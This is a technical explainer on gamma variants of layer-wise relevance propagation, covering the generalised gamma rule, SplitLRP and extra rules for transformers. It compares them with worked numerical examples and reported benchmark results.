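As the example of the two black pixels showed, LRP-gamma boosts the wrong term when a positive weight multiplies a negative input. For example, a neuron with no bias, inputs of −2 and −1, and weights of 1 and −3 has contributions of −2 and 3, which sum to a pre-activation of 1. At γ = 0.25, the terms become −2.5 and 3, so the shares are −5 and 6 instead of the −2 and 3 of LRP-0.

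The obvious correction is to boost positive contributions instead of positive weights. The two definitions have different numerators, and each divides by the sum of its own:

boosting weights: a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk^+)

boosting contributions: z_jk + γ z_jk^+

The table gives the shares of the two inputs.

| γ | Boosting positive weights | Boosting positive contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, 3 | −2, 3 |
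| 0.25 | −5, 6 | −1.14, 2.14 |
| 0.5 | undefined | −0.8, 1.8 |
| 1 | 4, −3 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| ∞ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

For very large γ, the weight-based version gives all the relevance to the input that lowered the pre-activation, and the contribution-based version gives all of it to the input that raised it.

The two definitions give the same rule only for non-negative inputs. If a_j is zero or positive, the positive part of a_j w_jk is a_j w_jk^+, so the two numerators are equal. If a_j is negative, a positive contribution requires a negative weight, so the two definitions boost weights of opposite sign.

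The denominator of the weight-based version is z_k + γ S_k, where S_k is the sum of the contributions made through positive weights. After a ReLU, S_k equals P_k. With negative inputs, S_k can be negative, as it is here (−2). The denominator is then zero at γ = −z_k / S_k. If all the weights of a neuron are positive, the rule has no effect, because every term is multiplied by 1 + γ and the factor cancels, which gives LRP-0 for any γ.

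### The generalised gamma rule

Boosting positive contributions is not enough if the pre-activation is negative. Suppose we flip the signs of both weights, to −1 and 3. The contributions are then 2 and −3, and the pre-activation is −1. If this is an output neuron with a relevance of −1, LRP-0 sends messages of 2 and −3. Boosting the positive contribution makes the denominator zero at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1 the messages are −4 and 3, so the input that raised the score gets negative relevance.

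Lifted gamma, Binder and colleagues' remedy for small denominators, does not prevent this sign reversal. At this neuron, it raises γ from 0.25 to 2.25 and gives messages of −1.86 and 0.86, which are moderate in size but still have the wrong signs.

Keyl, Bockmayr and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-level proteomic network prediction by explainable artificial intelligence*, extended the rule to treat both signs symmetrically. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, call the result the generalised LRP-gamma rule. It has two branches, with these numerators:

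if z_k > 0: a_j^+ (w_jk + γ w_jk^+) + a_j^− (w_jk + γ w_jk^−)

if z_k < 0: a_j^+ (w_jk + γ w_jk^−) + a_j^− (w_jk + γ w_jk^+)

The superscript − keeps negative numbers and replaces all others with zero, just as the superscript + keeps only positive numbers. Each branch divides by the sum of its numerators, including the bias term.

The formula is simpler than it looks, because either a_j^+ or a_j^− is always zero. In terms of contributions, the messages are

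R_j←k = (z_jk + γ z_jk^+) / (z_k + γ P_k) · R_k  if z_k > 0

R_j←k = (z_jk + γ z_jk^−) / (z_k − γ N_k) · R_k  if z_k < 0

The rule boosts contributions that have the same sign as the pre-activation. For the original neuron, with contributions of −2 and 3, it uses the first branch and gives the shares in the right-hand column of the table. For the reversed neuron, it uses the second branch. At γ = 0.25, the terms are 2 and −3.75, which sum to −1.75, so the shares are again −1.14 and 2.14. Multiplying them by the relevance of −1 gives messages of 1.14 and −2.14, which have the same signs as the contributions.

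The boosted contributions always outweigh the others, so the denominator is never closer to zero than z_k. The limit of 1 + 2/γ on how much a neuron can magnify relevance therefore holds again, whether its pre-activation is positive or negative.

Keyl and colleagues choose the branch by the sign of the neuron's activation rather than its pre-activation. This makes no difference for the two functions they consider, the ReLU and the identity. It would matter for a neuron that squares its input, because a pre-activation of −1 gives an activation of 1.

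They needed the extension to infer which proteins interact in an individual patient's tumour. Their network predicts the abundance of one protein from the abundances of others, so its inputs are standardised measurements and its outputs can be negative. They set γ to 0.01 because this had given the best results in earlier experiments. With γ this small, the rule is almost the same as LRP-0 at most neurons. On artificial data with 32 proteins, where the true interactions differed between samples, the absolute relevances ranked a true interaction above a false one 93% of the time.

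Bley and colleagues provide better evidence about γ itself. They explained a prediction's uncertainty, measured as the variance of ten networks' outputs. In their best-performing version, a feature's score is the variance of its relevance across the ten networks. They computed the relevances with both the generalised rule at γ = 0.2 and gradient times input. Because the networks use ReLUs, gradient times input is the same as LRP-0, so any difference between the two results comes from γ.

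In a removal test on seven tabular datasets, the average area under the curve was 0.269 with γ = 0.2 and 0.291 with gradient times input, where lower is better. The gamma rule was better on six datasets and tied on the seventh. With ten variants of a single network, made by switching off random neurons, the averages were 0.354 and 0.371, and gradient times input was better on one dataset. The improvement is modest but fairly consistent, even though networks with three hidden layers have little gradient noise to suppress. The test doesn't include the weight-based rule, so it can't show how much the correction for negative inputs contributes.

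For convolutional networks, Bley and colleagues used larger values of gamma near the input than near the output, as composites do. They chose 0.1 for the convolutional layers and 0.01 for the fully connected layers of VGG-16, and 0.3 and 0.1 for a network that predicts electricity prices. *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* also applies the generalised rule to a network that predicts patient survival.

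The generalised rule still gives no relevance to an input of zero, which in standardised data means an average value. But an average electricity price may well matter to a prediction. Bley and colleagues therefore replaced each input x of the price network with four inputs (1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x), at least three of which are always nonzero. Keyl and colleagues used x and 1 − x and added their relevance. Both changes must be made before training, so they don't help with an existing model. For pixels, the z^B rule avoids the problem without retraining.

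### Two streams with non-negative weights

Instead of changing the rule, one can rewrite the network so that negative contributions never occur. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, do this for ReLU networks by representing each activation as a difference of two numbers, a_j = p_j − n_j. They also separate each weight into its positive part w_jk^+ and the absolute value of its negative part, |w_jk^−|. Every neuron then computes two sums:

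u_k = Σ_j (w_jk^+ p_j + |w_jk^−| n_j)

v_k = Σ_j (|w_jk^−| p_j + w_jk^+ n_j)

Their difference u_k − v_k is the original pre-activation. The new pair is

p_k = max(u_k, v_k), n_k = v_k

and p_k − n_k = max(u_k − v_k, 0), which is the output of the ReLU. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but all its weights are non-negative.

If the p_j and n_j are also non-negative, there are no negative contributions, so LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus are the same rule. Zimmermann and Loho therefore set γ to 0 and add only a tiny stabiliser. They call the method SplitLRP.

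For the neuron with inputs −2 and −1 and weights 1 and −3, we can write the inputs as 0 − 2 and 0 − 1. The positive stream is then u = 3 and the negative stream is v = 2, so the output u − v is 1, as before. SplitLRP starts from the positive stream and assigns its entire relevance of 3 to the second input. Contribution-based z-plus also assigns all the relevance to the second input, but its total is the score of 1.

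However, the representation is not unique. If we write the same inputs as 1 − 3 and 1 − 2, then u = 7 and v = 6. The output is still 1, but the first input now gets 1/7 of the relevance and the second gets 6/7. This matters in practice because nothing cancels within a stream, so the values grow rapidly with depth. To control them, Zimmermann and Loho shrink a layer's values whenever one exceeds 10, then shift the two streams so that their difference matches the original activation. They prove that such shifts leave the gradients of both streams unchanged, but relevance shares depend on the activations as well as the weights, so the shifts can change a SplitLRP heatmap.

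An inactive neuron also keeps equal, usually nonzero values in both streams, so it can receive relevance. Zimmermann and Loho see an advantage in preserving this information, which the ReLU discards.

They tested the method on 566 ImageNet images with outlines of the labelled objects, after using 50 other images to choose the best layer for the heatmap. The table compares SplitLRP with LRP-gamma at γ = 0.25 and with random heatmaps. "Pointing" is the share of images in which the most relevant pixel lies on the object, and "mass" is the share of relevance inside its outline. The removal score measures the drop in the logit while the first 20% of the pixels are replaced by the image's average. Higher is better for these three measures, and lower is better for sensitivity to small changes in the image.

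| Network | Method | Pointing | Mass | Removal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SplitLRP | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-gamma, input layer | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | random | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.59 | – |
| ResNet-18 | SplitLRP | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | LRP-gamma | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | random | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.07 | – |

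On VGG-16, SplitLRP points to the object more often and is more stable, but it does worse than random heatmaps in the removal test. Part of the reason may be that its heatmap comes from one of the last convolutional layers, which has only 14 by 14 positions. Occlusion scores even lower, at 1.22, so this test may favour scattered pixels over connected regions. A coarse heatmap doesn't explain the results on ResNet-18, where the SplitLRP heatmap comes from the first convolution and LRP-gamma is better on every measure. Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitLRP as competitive with LRP-gamma in faithfulness, but these results don't support that.

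### Extra rules for transformers

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and stores a vector of numbers for each. Attention layers exchange information between tokens. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Attention computes

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

O = A V

where Q, K and V are linear functions of the tokens and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each row of A contains the weights with which one token averages the vectors in V.

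LRP-gamma applies only to linear layers, so other operations need their own rules. Activation functions simply pass their relevance on unchanged, as a ReLU does. Even so, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations left out the MLPs and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

The product A V is harder because both factors depend on the input. *AttnLRP* gives half of the relevance to each factor. The half that reaches A then has to pass through the softmax. If the softmax has inputs x_i and outputs s_i, and output i holds relevance R_i, input i receives

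x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

This comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input, and the constant term keeps some of the relevance. The simpler CP-LRP, which goes back to *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats A as fixed weights and sends all the relevance through V.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, causes a different problem. Take y_1 = x_1 / √(x_1² + x_2²) at the input (3, 4), where y_1 is 0.6. Gradient times input gives 0.384 for x_1 and −0.384 for x_2, which add up to zero because doubling both inputs doesn't change y_1. A program that uses the ordinary gradient here therefore loses the whole 0.6 without reporting an error. Treating the denominator as a constant fixes this, giving 0.6 to x_1 and nothing to x_2.

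LRP also needs a rule for the vector that many transformers add to each token to encode its place in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that ignoring the relevance of this vector violates conservation, and divides relevance between token and position in proportion to the two terms of the sum.

### Gamma in the linear layers of transformers

*AttnLRP* uses LRP-epsilon in the linear layers by default and LRP-gamma only in vision transformers. It reports a lot of noise in the heatmaps of vision transformers but none in the explanations of language models. For language models, the method therefore stays close to LRP-0 in the linear layers.

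In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches or include convolutions. They use γ = 0.25 in the linear layers of every network and 0.05 in the convolutions of EfficientViT, whose deep stack of convolutions requires a lower value. They describe γ as the method's only tuned quantity.

The printed formula boosts positive weights. How much this differs from boosting positive contributions depends on the layer's inputs. The second layer of an MLP often follows a GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that never falls below −0.17, so there the two definitions nearly agree. The first layer of the MLP and the layers that compute Q, K and V usually receive normalised vectors, which have many positive and many negative values. If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to those of the weights, about half of the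 boosted contributions are negative. Raising γ then doesn't systematically favour positive evidence, and the denominator can reach zero.

This also makes values of γ hard to compare between papers. The removal curves for SwinV2-Tiny suggested a γ of around 1,000 for a rule that boosts positive contributions. The weight-based formula is a different rule, so a γ of 0.25 for a similar network under that formula does not simply mean a weaker version of the same adjustment.

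On five networks, the relevance that reaches the pixels under HiLRP sums to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the deviation to the gamma rule in the convolutions and in the layer that turns pixels into tokens. But the denominator in their formula is the sum of the numerators plus one millionth, so the gamma rule alone should lose almost no relevance. Relevance absorbed by biases is a more likely cause.

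They also found that γ can affect whether relevance is conserved, as well as how the heatmap looks. On Swin and PVT-v2, conservation held at every setting. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero, and conservation recovered only at the largest value they tried. Localisation depended on γ in every network. They suggest choosing γ separately for each layer while requiring that relevance be conserved.

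Pointing scores would not have revealed these problems. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the same five networks without rules for the additional operations, the total relevance was zero on four of them and 3.08 times the logit on the fifth. The most relevant pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, compared with 96% to 98% for HiLRP. The objects in these images are large and central, so a high pointing score is easy to achieve.

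### Agreement with leaving tokens out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses occlusion as the standard for judging relevance scores in language models. The experimenters used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the tokens' relevance.

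On single sentences, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On full reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Switching off the softmax rule in only the first six layers raised the single-sentence correlation to just 0.29, but switching it off in only the last six raised it to 0.55. The departure from leave-one-out therefore arises mainly in the later attention layers. However, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP in the removal test on the same sentences.

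The rule for products is a second source of disagreement. Let f = x_1 x_2 x_3, which equals 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). Setting any input to zero lowers f by 24. If the network computes (x_1 x_2) x_3, splitting relevance in half at each product gives x_1, x_2 and x_3 relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x_1 (x_2 x_3), the relevances are 12, 6 and 6.

LRP-0 matches leave-one-out exactly in a linear model, so the linear layers alone do not cause error. Any γ above zero breaks this agreement if some contributions are positive and others negative.

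In a deeper network, γ can still improve the agreement with occlusion. In the small ReLU network at x = (2, 1), the occlusion drops are 1 and 2. The relevances are 0.61 and 1.39 with γ = 0.25, and 0 and 2 with LRP-0, so the ratio with γ = 0.25 is much closer to that of the drops. The description of the BERT experiments mentions only LRP-epsilon for the linear layers, so it doesn't show which of these effects would be stronger in a transformer.
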